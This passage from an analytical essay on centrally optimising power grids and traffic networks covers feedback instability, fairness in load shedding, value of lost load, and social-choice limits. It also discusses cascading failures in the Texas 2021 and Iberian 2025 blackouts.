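In other words, retraining the model on the data it has produced gives the same model back. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

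ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the outcomes can move when the settings change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum by at least γ, and its slope must not change faster than β as the settings or data change. For the traffic forecast with a squared-error loss, γ and β are both 2 and ε is k, so the condition is k < 1. If the condition fails, or if the loss is not curved or smooth enough, retraining may never settle.

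An app can handle a larger k if it changes its forecast more gradually. If it moves the forecast only halfway towards the latest traffic count, then with k = 1.5 the forecasts run 50, 37.5, 40.6, 39.8 and settle at 40. Similarly, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds of training leads to a stable point in a broader class of problems. So the wild swings in the table come largely from a poor update method, which engineers can fix.

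A stable forecast may still be a bad one to publish. Suppose the road works best with 60 cars a minute. The forecast of 40 is accurate but leaves a third of that capacity unused. To attract 60 cars, the app would have to publish a false forecast of about 27, and drivers would learn to allow for the error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the loss at a stable point can be arbitrarily far above the lowest achievable loss, and gives an example in which retraining converges to the worst possible choice. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and best choices are close together when people respond only weakly, but in that case the problem is small anyway.

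Their framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same response. But drivers may ignore an app in April if it sent them into a traffic jam in March. Lucas's objection then applies again, because k depends on the app's past behaviour.

### Braess's paradox

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and ends with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

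The government now builds a free link between the two midpoints, so short that crossing it takes no time. A driver can take the northern narrow road, cross over and finish on the southern narrow road. At first this takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so other drivers switch to it. When all 4,000 do, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the trip takes 80. No driver can save time by switching back, because either old route would now take 85 minutes.

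A central router could assign 2,000 drivers to each of the old routes and get everyone there in 65 minutes. But any driver who took the link instead would arrive in 40, so the plan lasts only if people follow instructions that make their trips 25 minutes longer. Better computation cannot remove that incentive. The authority could close the link, or charge a toll that drivers consider as bad as a 25-minute delay, but both require powers over the road as well as a good routing program.

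Some drivers can disobey without raising the average journey time. If 1,000 use the link and the rest divide evenly, those 1,000 take 50 minutes and the others take 70, so the average is still 65. The lowest average, about 64.7 minutes, comes from sending 500 drivers across the link, who arrive in 45 minutes while the other 3,500 take 67.5. Even the best plan therefore treats people unequally for no reason they would recognise, which probably makes them less likely to comply.

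Real navigation apps have caused milder versions of this problem. In 2017 they sent so many drivers through the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a Google experiment showing that coordination can also help. For six months in ten US cities, Google Maps switched every day or so between its normal routing and a version that steered trips away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city. This version changed the recommended route for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% across all affected roads.

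This is good evidence that a central router can improve traffic a little without any power to compel drivers. However, the account is Google's own. The alternative routes also took about as long as the originals, so the experiment did not test whether drivers would accept a 25-minute delay for the common good. A router could also account for drivers who ignore its advice. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) found that a program that estimated how many drivers would comply did better on a simulated road grid than one that assumed they all would. The paper leaves to future work the case in which compliance depends on circumstances, such as the length of the detour.

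### Prices that chase demand

Electricity prices can swing for the same reason as the traffic forecasts. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a grid that passes wholesale prices directly to customers. Customers do not tell the operator beforehand how they will respond to a price, so the operator finds out only from the demand that follows.

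In a simplified version, supply and demand match at £50, and producers supply 10 more megawatts for each £1 increase in price. The operator sets each new price at the level where supply would meet the demand it has just seen. If each £1 increase reduces demand by 8 megawatts, a price of £60 cuts demand by 80 megawatts from its level at £50. Producers can meet this lower demand at £42, so the operator sets that price next. Demand then rises, the price goes to £56.40, and the swings gradually die away. If batteries and smart appliances double customers' response to 16 megawatts, the price goes from £60 to £34 to £75.60, and the swings keep growing.

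Roozbehani and colleagues found that prices become more volatile as the ratio of customers' price response to producers' rises, and may become unstable once it exceeds one. The ratio is 0.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. A controller between the wholesale and retail prices can make prices steadier, but with some loss of efficiency. These findings come from theory and simulation, and the model leaves out overloaded lines and limits on generators.

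Kudela and colleagues found a low response, which suggests that most grids are some way from this danger on ordinary days. The ratio could still exceed one on a cold evening, when nearly every plant is at full output and producers can hardly respond. Batteries also respond far more than people do, so a figure for total household consumption is a poor guide to how a grid with millions of batteries would behave.

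*The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) gives a reason to worry less about home batteries all charging at once. It reviews 18 simulations of batteries that respond to prices or network charges. Almost all predicted new peaks in local demand as batteries charged together in the cheapest hours, but none included the effect of charging on the price. Hirth's own simulation used German data and assumed that half of all households owned a battery. The local peak rose by 83% when charging had no effect on the price, but fell by 6% when charging raised the price, because the batteries then spread their charging over more hours.

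The two papers reach different conclusions about price feedback because they assume different things about foresight. Hirth assumes that electricity retailers predict how their customers' batteries will respond, and that the prices households see already reflect this. Retailers have a financial reason to predict accurately, since one that buys too little power for the cheap hours has to pay for the shortfall. But Hirth acknowledges that identical batteries facing a price announced in advance could all charge in an hour that was slightly cheaper. Once retailers expected this, that hour would become the most expensive, and charging could jump back and forth between hours. Peaks might also appear in wealthy suburbs where many neighbours own batteries.

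Hirth reviews a British trial of 708 battery installations in low-income homes, under a fixed tariff that made power cheapest between 2 and 5 a.m. Average imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above the evening peak before the batteries were installed. A central optimiser that set prices would have to anticipate such responses. If enough owners agreed, it could control the batteries directly instead of announcing prices, as some retailers already do under contract.

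### Whether people take part

Field trials differ widely on how much people respond. *The Impact of Dynamic Prices on Electric Vehicle Public Charging Demand* (Bernard, Hackett and colleagues, 2025) found that a 40% price cut in a British experiment on public car charging raised charging on one platform by 117%. That is a far stronger response than the average Kudela and colleagues found for electricity demand in general. But about half the increase came from drivers who switched from other charging apps, which a national operator would not count as new demand.

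Automatic control can also work very well for people who accept it. *AI in Charge*, by Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, reports that a tariff under which AI decides when to charge customers' cars cut household demand in peak hours by 42%. *If you build it, they may not come*, by Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), tested how many people would accept such control by randomly assigning 12,174 households with electric cars in a Californian county to different offers. Some offers included an app that would schedule charging and have the car ready by a time the driver chose. With no payment, 1.0% joined. At $40 a month, 4.6% did, and those who joined rarely switched on the automatic scheduling. The researchers found no meaningful effect on electricity use across the population.

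If 4.6% of households each cut their peak demand by 42%, the total would fall by less than 2%. This is only a rough guide because the two trials took place in different countries, but it shows how misleading a trial on volunteers can be. Some participants also take back control when remote control is most needed. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites a 2017 report that up to 30% of households in remote thermostat control schemes override the setting during an event.

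### Learning, experimenting and allowing for error

Central control of a system that depends on people may still be possible despite these problems. A controller can learn how people respond, run experiments, or choose actions that work tolerably well across a range of responses. These methods are all standard practice in some settings, but they are harder to apply to a whole country.

An optimiser needs varied data to learn how people respond. If it has always charged between 20p and 30p, it has no direct evidence about 60p. Even a long history may not be enough. Of the studies that Kudela and colleagues collected, only eight used randomised experiments or similarly reliable designs to measure the short-run response to price. After adjustment for differences between studies, the estimated effect of a 10% price rise from those eight ranges from a cut in consumption of about 2% to an increase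 of 2.5%. AI can learn more from the available data, but it can predict the response to a policy that nobody has faced only by assuming that people will behave as they did under some other policy.

Experiments can supply the missing evidence, and they work best when effects disappear quickly. Google could compare one day with the next because a detour on Monday barely affects Tuesday's traffic. A new tariff has longer-lasting effects because it influences which heating system people buy. One study that Kudela and colleagues cite found that the response to a price change tripled between six months and two years, so a six-month trial would have missed most of it. If a country tried five tariffs for two years each, its equipment and its people's expectations would change along the way, so it could not compare the tariffs from the same starting point.

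Small trials avoid some of this expense but can mislead. In Hirth's simulation with fixed prices, a few batteries lowered the local peak, and new peaks appeared only once 15–20% of households had a battery. A trial with 2% of households would have looked like a success. A price that applies to the whole country also leaves no untreated group for comparison, and a mistake affects everyone at once.

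The third option is to plan for being wrong. In the traffic example, suppose k could be anything from 0.5 to 3. An app that moves its forecast 40% of the way towards each day's traffic will reach a stable forecast for any k in that range. If k were known to be 0.5, the app could find the stable forecast in one step, but with the cautious 40% setting it needs six days to remove 99% of the error. On a power grid, caution mostly means spare capacity. An operator that expects a price signal to free between 500 and 2,000 megawatts can count on only 500, and has to pay for up to 1,500 megawatts of reserves that it may never use.

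The protection also covers only the responses the designers considered. If software in homes and cars later reacts more strongly and k rises above 4, the cautious app's forecasts will swing further each day too. The operator would have to notice the change and reduce the step again while drivers were already responding to the bad forecasts.

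## Who decides what the system should optimise

An optimiser that predicted everyone's responses perfectly would still need an objective function, and people disagree about what that function should reward. The disagreement is strongest during a shortage, when some people have to go without.

### A four-hour power cut

Suppose a grid is 100 megawatts short for four hours, so the operator has to withhold 400 megawatt-hours, which engineers call load shedding. It can cut two districts. Each megawatt-hour lost costs Hilltop £10,000 and Dockside £3,000. If h and d are the megawatt-hours withheld from each, the problem is

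minimise 10,000h + 3,000d, subject to h + d = 400, h ≥ 0, d ≥ 0.

Each megawatt-hour of power cuts moved from Dockside to Hilltop adds £7,000, so the cheapest plan cuts only Dockside and costs £1.2 million. A constraint that requires an even split raises the cost by £1.4 million, to £2.6 million.

The values are the same at the next shortage, so the system cuts power to Dockside again. After ten shortages, Dockside has spent 40 hours without power and Hilltop none. If the objective gave more weight to each further cut to the same area, the system would eventually cut power to Hilltop too, but someone would have to decide how much weight to add.

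Economists have a good argument for the cheap plan. Compared with an even split, it costs Dockside another £600,000 and saves Hilltop £2 million. If Hilltop paid Dockside £1 million, both would be better off. But the argument depends on Hilltop paying, which a dispatch program can't arrange. The program can calculate that an even split costs £1.4 million more in total, but not whether a country ought to pay that for fairness. A survey could measure how much people would pay for a fairer split, but someone would have to decide whose answers count.

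RAND warns that an AI might divert power from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance, because AI systems have no human ethics. The two-line programme above diverts power from Dockside without any AI, and an engineer who followed it would do the same.

Engineers can write fairness into the problem. *Fairly Extreme* (2023) describes two ways to do this, changing the objective or adding a constraint, and uses the second to trace how cost rises as cuts become more equal. *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) measures inequality between points on the grid with a version of the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Without a fairness term, the loss of a generator left particular places at far higher risk. Spreading the cuts only marginally increased the total power withheld, but that total is a poor measure of cost. In the Hilltop example,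 an even split withholds the same 400 megawatt-hours and costs more than twice as much.

### Putting a price on an outage

The £10,000 and £3,000 are values of lost load. SEM Committee's *Calculation of a single Value of Lost Load within the SEM* (2023), from the body that regulates the all-Ireland electricity market, defines the value as consumers' average willingness to pay to avoid an additional period without power. Researchers estimate it in three main ways:

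- Surveys ask people what they would pay to avoid an outage, or what payment they would accept to put up with one.
- Studies of behaviour look at what people already spend on protection, such as generators.
- Production estimates divide the value of a firm's output by the electricity it uses. A workshop that adds £50,000 of value with 10 megawatt-hours loses roughly £5,000 for each one it goes without.

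NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* used a survey to estimate the value at £23,271 per megawatt-hour, close to the 2011 figure adjusted for inflation. Ecorys' *Determining the 'Value of Lost Load' of Electricity in the Netherlands* found an average of about €69,000, ranging from about €20,000 for small and medium-sized industrial firms to over €100,000 for transport companies. The British figure is a poor guide to long outages. Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) points out that it comes from questions about short outages and so misses harms that begin only later.

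Ovaere, Heylen and colleagues (2019) report in *How detailed value of lost load data impact power system reliability decisions* that operators commonly use one value for everyone. Using a single value is a decision about fairness, though it may not look like one. If the operator used the average of £6,500 for both Hilltop and Dockside, every split would appear to cost £2.6 million, and the program would have no basis for singling out Dockside.

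Ovaere and colleagues tested more detailed values on a simulated five-node network. Their inequality index is zero when everyone loses power in proportion to demand, and higher when the losses fall on fewer people.

| Country whose values they used | Cost saving, cuts by place | Cost saving, cuts by type of customer | Inequality, one value | Inequality, by place | Inequality, by type of customer |
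|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3% | 9% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| United States | 11% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Norway | 20% | 43% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

They conclude that greater efficiency brings greater inequality. But in their figures, cutting power by type of customer was both cheaper and less unequal than cutting it by place, so smart meters that can disconnect particular customers might ease the trade-off. Households would still often be the ones to lose power, because in the American data an outage on a winter weekday afternoon costs small businesses about 300 times as much per megawatt-hour as it costs homes.

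Willingness to pay also favours the rich. Suppose an extra pound is worth less to people the more they have, in proportion to 1/y for someone with income y. If an outage does harm h, a household will pay up to the amount p at which p/y = h, so

p = h × y.

Two households that suffer equally will then name sums in proportion to their incomes. If Hilltop's households earn £80,000 and Dockside's £24,000, income explains the whole difference between £10,000 and £3,000, and the cheap plan cuts Dockside because it is poor. Alternatively, Hilltop might have more electric heating and suffer more, and the two values do not show which explanation is right.

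Planners could correct for this by dividing each value by income, but doing so is itself a judgement about how much a pound matters to different people. PSE Healthy Energy's *Equity in Energy Resilience Report* (2024) adds that many estimates build in income and property values directly, so an hour of a poorer person's time counts for less. *How Valuable is the Reliability of Residential Electricity Supply in Low-Income Countries?* found that households in Nepal, which had a long period of planned power cuts until 2016, would pay an average of $1.11 a month for a better supply, but this clearly doesn't mean that blackouts hardly bothered them.

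### Arrow's theorem

A government could ask people to rank the options instead of valuing them in money. Suppose three voters have to decide which service to protect in a shortage. Anna's order is homes, trains, water pumps. Ben's is trains, pumps, homes, and Carla's is pumps, homes, trains. By two votes to one, they prefer homes to trains, trains to pumps, and pumps to homes. No objective function can represent this, because homes would need a higher score than trains, trains than pumps, and pumps than homes. Whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner. If the voters first choose between homes and trains, then between the winner and pumps, pumps win. If they start with trains and pumps, homes win.

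The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that cleverer voting rules cannot remove the difficulty entirely. When there are at least three options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must violate one of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
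- No one person's preferences always prevail.

The designers of a central optimiser therefore cannot claim to have derived its weights neutrally from people's rankings. A consistent objective is still possible, since a minister can simply choose one, and some choices may still be better than others. The theorem applies to parliaments as much as to computers, so it gives no particular reason to keep AI out.

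One way around Arrow's result is to use information about how strongly people feel, which his rankings leave out. Willingness to pay provides this information, but using it gives rich people more influence. Majority voting also works when the dispute is about a single quantity, such as how much to spend on reliability, and everyone likes an amount less the further it is from their favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every alternative. But an optimiser for five networks needs several weights at once, and voting on them can again produce cycles.

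A consistent result may still be unfair. If Hilltop has 60,000 voters and Dockside has 40,000, and everyone votes to protect their own district, Dockside loses every time.

### Problems without an agreed definition

Voting and surveys both rely on people agreeing about what the problem is. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber argued that in public policy they usually do not. They contrasted "tame" problems, such as chess puzzles, with "wicked" ones. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because how someone describes it depends on the solution they have in mind. It also has no clear end point and no test that proves an answer correct. Every attempt to solve it has lasting consequences, so planners can't experiment freely.

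Dispatching power stations this afternoon is close to a tame problem. Deciding where a region should get its water in 2050 is a wicked one, because one person sees a shortage of reservoirs, another sees leaking pipes and a third sees too many new houses. Each description leads to a different objective function. Rittel and Webber separated the two kinds of problem too sharply, since most planning has tame parts that a solver can handle well. AI could also show each side what its preferred objective would lead to, which might change some minds but would not settle which description was right.

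### Plans that stop being optimal

Even a government with one settled objective can have trouble keeping to the best plan. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which, like Lucas's critique, starts from people's expectations about policy. One of their examples concerns houses on a flood plain. With some invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Building there would gain the owners £20 million. Floods would then do £100 million of damage, unless the government spent £60 million on a dam.
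2. The best outcome for the country is no houses, so the government announces that it will never build the dam.
3. If the houses go up anyway, the dam becomes worthwhile, because £60 million is less than £100 million.
4. Owners foresee this and build. The government pays for the dam, and the country is £40 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

The plan failed because the government was free to choose again, even though the arithmetic was correct and the government's goals never changed. A central optimiser that recalculates the best plan every day has the same freedom, and a better solver would only make its changes of plan easier to predict.

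The remedy is a rule that the optimiser cannot break, such as a law against protecting new houses on the flood plain. But a rigid rule can cause harm when something unexpected happens, and most legislatures can repeal earlier laws.

### The Texas data-centre pause

Texas shows how quickly political decisions can overtake a plan. In April ERCOT (2026) forecast that demand on its grid could reach about 368 gigawatts by 2032, more than four times the record. ERCOT later acknowledged that few people in the industry found this credible. In June the state's Public Utility Commission told ERCOT to base a new forecast on Batch Zero, its first joint study of requests to connect large users (75 megawatts or more).

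On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, who was up for re-election in November, ordered an audit of the data centres seeking connection and said that none could proceed until it was complete. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day. KWBU (2026) reported that ERCOT also had to delay the new forecast, which relied on the Batch Zero study. The governor's decision therefore changed future demand as well as delaying the forecast of it.

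The pause was narrower than many headlines implied. It stopped new grid approvals for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more (The National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*), but did not affect data centres already operating (Linklaters, *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*). Developers could still build their own power supply or locate outside ERCOT's grid, such as in El Paso (The Texas Tribune). Still, 17 large users, mostly data centres, were waiting only for final approval, and together they would eventually draw about 6.6 gigawatts (Utility Dive, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

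A model that predicts load from weather, prices and construction has no variable for any of this. A planner could have added a probability that the governor would intervene, but had few precedents to estimate it from. Preparing for both outcomes would have been more useful, though more expensive.

The model's inputs may also influence politicians. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) justifies intervening partly by pointing to 474 gigawatts of connection requests, more than five times the record peak. Utility Dive cites experts who think much of this is speculative or duplicated. If they are right, an inflated figure was used to argue for stopping the queue.

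Abbott then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until the legislature passes new protections (Foxhall, 2026, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*). She takes office on 19 January 2027, and FOX 4's *Gina Hinojosa's victory in Texas governor's race a historic shift* reports that at least one state lawmaker wants the emergency powers she will inherit to be limited before then. An optimiser that followed the state's instructions would have needed a new objective in August and might need another in January, perhaps set by an office with different powers.

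### Weights that institutions already set

Supporters of central optimisation can reply that governments already make these choices without philosophical agreement. Regulators choose values of lost load, and tariffs determine who pays for a new line. EU law lets each country choose its own level of supply security, and ACM's *The value of lost load for electricity in the Netherlands* gives the Dutch regulator a figure to use in that choice. In Texas, lawmakers have decided that some large users should face cuts in an emergency, and ERCOT is building a control-room tool to order those cuts.

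Emergency plans also set weights. Britain's plan for a long shortage exempts certain essential sites and cuts power to everyone else in turn. A rota like this would divide the outages between Hilltop and Dockside, and so incur the £1.4 million cost without anyone having written the figure down. An explicit objective has the advantage that people can see this cost and argue about it.

People can only debate an objective properly if they can see the data behind it. Texas's first survey of data centres' water and power use got replies from 28 of 377 companies. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that by early December, 95% of projects had responded to an audit that could lead to their being denied a grid connection. But only six of more than 400 had said they were willing to make their answers public.

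The reply is stronger within one sector, where a single regulator can set the weights and defend them, than across several. Suppose a British operator is 10 megawatts short for four hours and can cut power to either homes or a railway. At NERA's value, cutting off the homes costs about £930,000. Cutting off the railway delays 20,000 passengers by two hours each. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth £10, the delay costs £400,000 and the operator should cut off the railway. If it is worth £25, the delay costs £1 million and the operator should cut off the homes. An energy regulator and a transport ministry could each have good reasons for its own figure without either having decided how to weigh power cuts in homes against delays to passengers.

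Texas had this difficulty even though one governor gave all the orders. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes separate instructions, issued between June and September, to the utility commission and ERCOT, the water board and the environmental agency. The environmental agency resumed issuing permits in November, but at the end of that month The National Law Review found no sign that the grid pause had ended. A developer could therefore get permission to build a data centre that it could not connect to the grid.

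A country could avoid comparing sectors directly by having each ministry set a minimum level of service and letting the optimiser minimise cost within those limits. This would work on most days, and the shadow prices would show ministers how much each minimum was adding to the cost. But in a severe shortage, the optimiser could not meet all the minimums. It would then need a ranking of homes, trains and pumps, and the country would need a law giving someone the authority to set that ranking.

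## How a centrally run network could fail, or be misused

A law can specify who ranks homes, trains and pumps, but it can't prevent the system that applies the ranking from breaking down or being misused. A mistake by a single national controller could affect the whole country at once. Failures of separate controllers can also spread, so a fair comparison has to start with how failures move between networks.

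### Cascades in coupled networks

The best-known model comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010. It works like this:

1. A power network and a communications network have the same number of nodes. Each node has random links within its own network and depends on one partner in the other.
2. Some power nodes fail, and their partners fail with them.
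3. The gaps cut some surviving nodes off from the largest connected cluster in their network. The model counts these as failed too, so their partners also fail.
4. Step 3 repeats in one network and then the other until nothing more fails.

Suppose each node has a links on average, and a fraction p of the nodes survives the first blow. One large network on its own keeps a working core as long as p is above 1/a. Two coupled networks need p to be above about 2.46/a. With four links per node, the formulas give these results:

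| Nodes removed at first | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually as the initial damage increases, but the coupled pair falls from 37% to zero when that damage rises by one percentage point. Highly connected hubs protect a single network against random failures, but they help less in a coupled pair because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

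Researchers often illustrate the model with Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a review of this work, describes power stations and communication servers shutting each other down in turn. UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, carried out the official investigation and mostly blamed overloaded lines. A Swiss line touched a tree at 3:01 a.m. and disconnected. A second overheated and failed 24 minutes later. The remaining links to Italy disconnected within seconds, and the Italian grid collapsed about two and a half minutes after that. This sequence explains the collapse without any server failures.

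Later work also casts doubt on the model's main lesson. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) applied similar ideas to Italy's actual network and found it robust against total failure, although parts of it were very vulnerable. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) compared the abstract model with three that include the physics of power flow. The abstract model was safest with no coupling between power and communications, but in the physical models more coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case, where every communication failure immediately caused a grid failure.

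This is probably because links in the abstract model can only do harm. In a real grid, a working link lets a control room relieve an overloaded line, and a power station that loses contact can often carry on at its last settings. A central optimiser would resemble the dangerous case if equipment shut down whenever it stopped receiving instructions. The abstract model can also make a grid look too safe. Korkali and colleagues found power grids much more vulnerable than simple contagion models suggest. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to other lines, some far away.

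### Texas, February 2021

Texas generates much of its electricity from gas, and the equipment that produces the gas needs electricity. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report from the US energy regulator and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, explains how both failed together:

- 8–13 February: Freezing rain and cold stop wind turbines and gas wells.
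- 15 February, midnight to 2 a.m.: So many power stations fail that the grid's frequency drops. ERCOT orders power cuts, which eventually reach 20,000 megawatts.
- 15 February, 7 a.m., to 17 February, 1 p.m.: An average of 34,000 megawatts of generation is unavailable, nearly half the record winter demand.
- 17 February: The fall in gas production reaches its worst point, with Texas output about 70% below January's average.

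During the Texas power crisis of 2021, more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, many from hypothermia or carbon monoxide poisoning. EBSCO's *2021 Texas power crisis* puts the death toll at 246 or more. According to a headline from the television station NBC 5, the grid operator, ERCOT, said the grid had come within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of a blackout that could have lasted months.

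Some of the power cuts made the shortage worse by stopping gas production. Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed had no protection from the cuts, because they were not on the lists of critical sites. ERCOT had not expected its cuts to affect gas production, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, by MMUA, an association of Minnesota utilities. If cutting off 1,000 megawatts of demand also stopped enough gas to lose 200 megawatts of generation, the operator would have to cut another 200, which would lose another 40, and so on until the cuts totalled 1,250 megawatts. If each cut lost half its own size in generation, the total would be 2,000. If each cut lost as much generation as it saved in demand, no amount of cutting would end the shortage.

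A coordinator with data on both networks would have avoided cutting power to the gas facilities, but the benefit would probably have been limited. Across the region, problems with gas supply caused 27% of generator outages, and power failures caused 21.5% of the fall in gas production. If these shares can be multiplied, power failures at gas facilities account for about 6% of the lost generation, or roughly 2,000 of the 34,000 megawatts. A coordinator could have prevented only part of that loss, because weather also brought down lines to the gas facilities. Coordination would still have been worthwhile, since 2,000 megawatts could supply 500,000 homes at 4 kilowatts each, but it required a list of critical sites more than an optimiser.

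A coordinator could not have thawed the equipment or imported enough power to replace the lost output. Argonne National Laboratory's *Feb. 2021 Electricity Blackouts and Natural Gas Shortages in Texas* (2021) says that the connections to neighbouring grids were too small to cover a 20-gigawatt shortfall, and that those grids were in trouble too. Protecting instruments and turbine blades from ice would have helped much more. FERC and NERC estimate that it could have cut the capacity lost to freezing in ERCOT's area by 67%.

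A central planner with power over the owners could have required this protection years earlier, but so could an ordinary regulator. The planner would also have needed accurate data, since 81% of generator outages happened at temperatures above the minimum that owners had stated for their equipment.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout was much faster. The voltage was too high, whereas grid operators normally worry about too little power. A power line tends to raise the voltage when it carries little power. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work.

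ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, and POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Spanish and French operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which stops the swings but raises the voltage. |
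| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb at many points. Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with a loss of 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnects in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
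| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses. |

Spanish rules let most renewable plants absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, in a fixed proportion to their output. A hypothetical plant that absorbs 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 when its output fell to 50, even if the voltage was too high. A plant that disconnects absorbs nothing, so each disconnection raised the voltage and helped cause the next. The automatic emergency plans worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for falling frequency. The plans disconnected customers, which tends to raise the voltage further by reducing demand.

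More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain.

Spain already had a single coordinator for its transmission network, Red Eléctrica. When the voltage began to climb, about 58% of the country's shunt-reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand. The last group of disconnections came 21 seconds after the first large one. A central optimiser controlling the reactors might have acted in time, but so might a simple device at each reactor that responds to the local voltage. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors, and its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

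The strongest argument for joint optimisation comes from what happened half an hour earlier. The operators followed an agreed procedure for stopping the swings, and it raised the voltage. A program that calculated the effects on both the swings and the voltage might have found a safer way to stop the swings. But it would have needed a good model of the grid, and several large generators did less to control the voltage than the rules required. Many small rooftop solar systems, which grid operators could not see or control, also disconnected.

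Some of the delay was regulatory. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the problem with renewable plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve a rule change.

### One controller or ten

Suppose that a national controller has a 1% chance of failing in any year, and that a failure shuts down the whole country. The alternative is ten regional controllers, each with the same 1% chance of failing and each covering a tenth of the country. The expected area lost is the same, because 10 × 1% × 1/10 = 1%. But if the regional failures are independent, the chance that all ten happen in the same year is

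0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

compared with 1% for the single controller. This difference matters because a region that fails alone can get help. In Spain, several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco, whose grids were still running, helped to restart the country.

Shared software removes most of the advantage. If a bug common to all ten controllers causes one in ten of each controller's failures, it has a 0.1% chance of stopping the whole country each year. That is a tenth of the single controller's risk, but 10¹⁷ times the risk if the ten failed independently. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, warn that a compromised AI supply chain can create the same risk across otherwise unconnected organisations. Ten control rooms that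 rent the same model from the same company may therefore have a risk closer to that of one controller than to that of ten independent ones.

Using different software helps less than one might expect. In a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

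Ten connected controllers can pose a greater risk of national failure than one, because a failure in any of them can spread. At least one of the ten fails in about 9.6% of years. If a fifth of those failures spread to the whole country, the chance of a national failure is 1.9% a year, nearly double the 1% for a single controller. The risks are about equal if one failure in ten spreads. A country could also bring a single controller's risk below 1% by spending much more on testing it. The case for ten controllers is therefore strong only if they use different software and can disconnect from a failing neighbour in time.

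### Normal accidents and optimised fragility

The American sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have serious accidents however carefully people ran them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he identified two properties that make this likely. The first is complex interactions, where small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw or can follow as they happen. The second is tight coupling, where each effect quickly leads to the next, with no slack to stop it. By "normal" he meant that such accidents come from the system's structure, not that they are frequent.

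Perrow saw a dilemma in controlling these systems. Complex interactions need people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling needs rehearsed responses under central direction, and an organisation cannot easily provide both. The Iberian blackout had both properties, since a remedy for one problem contributed to another and the final cascade took seconds.

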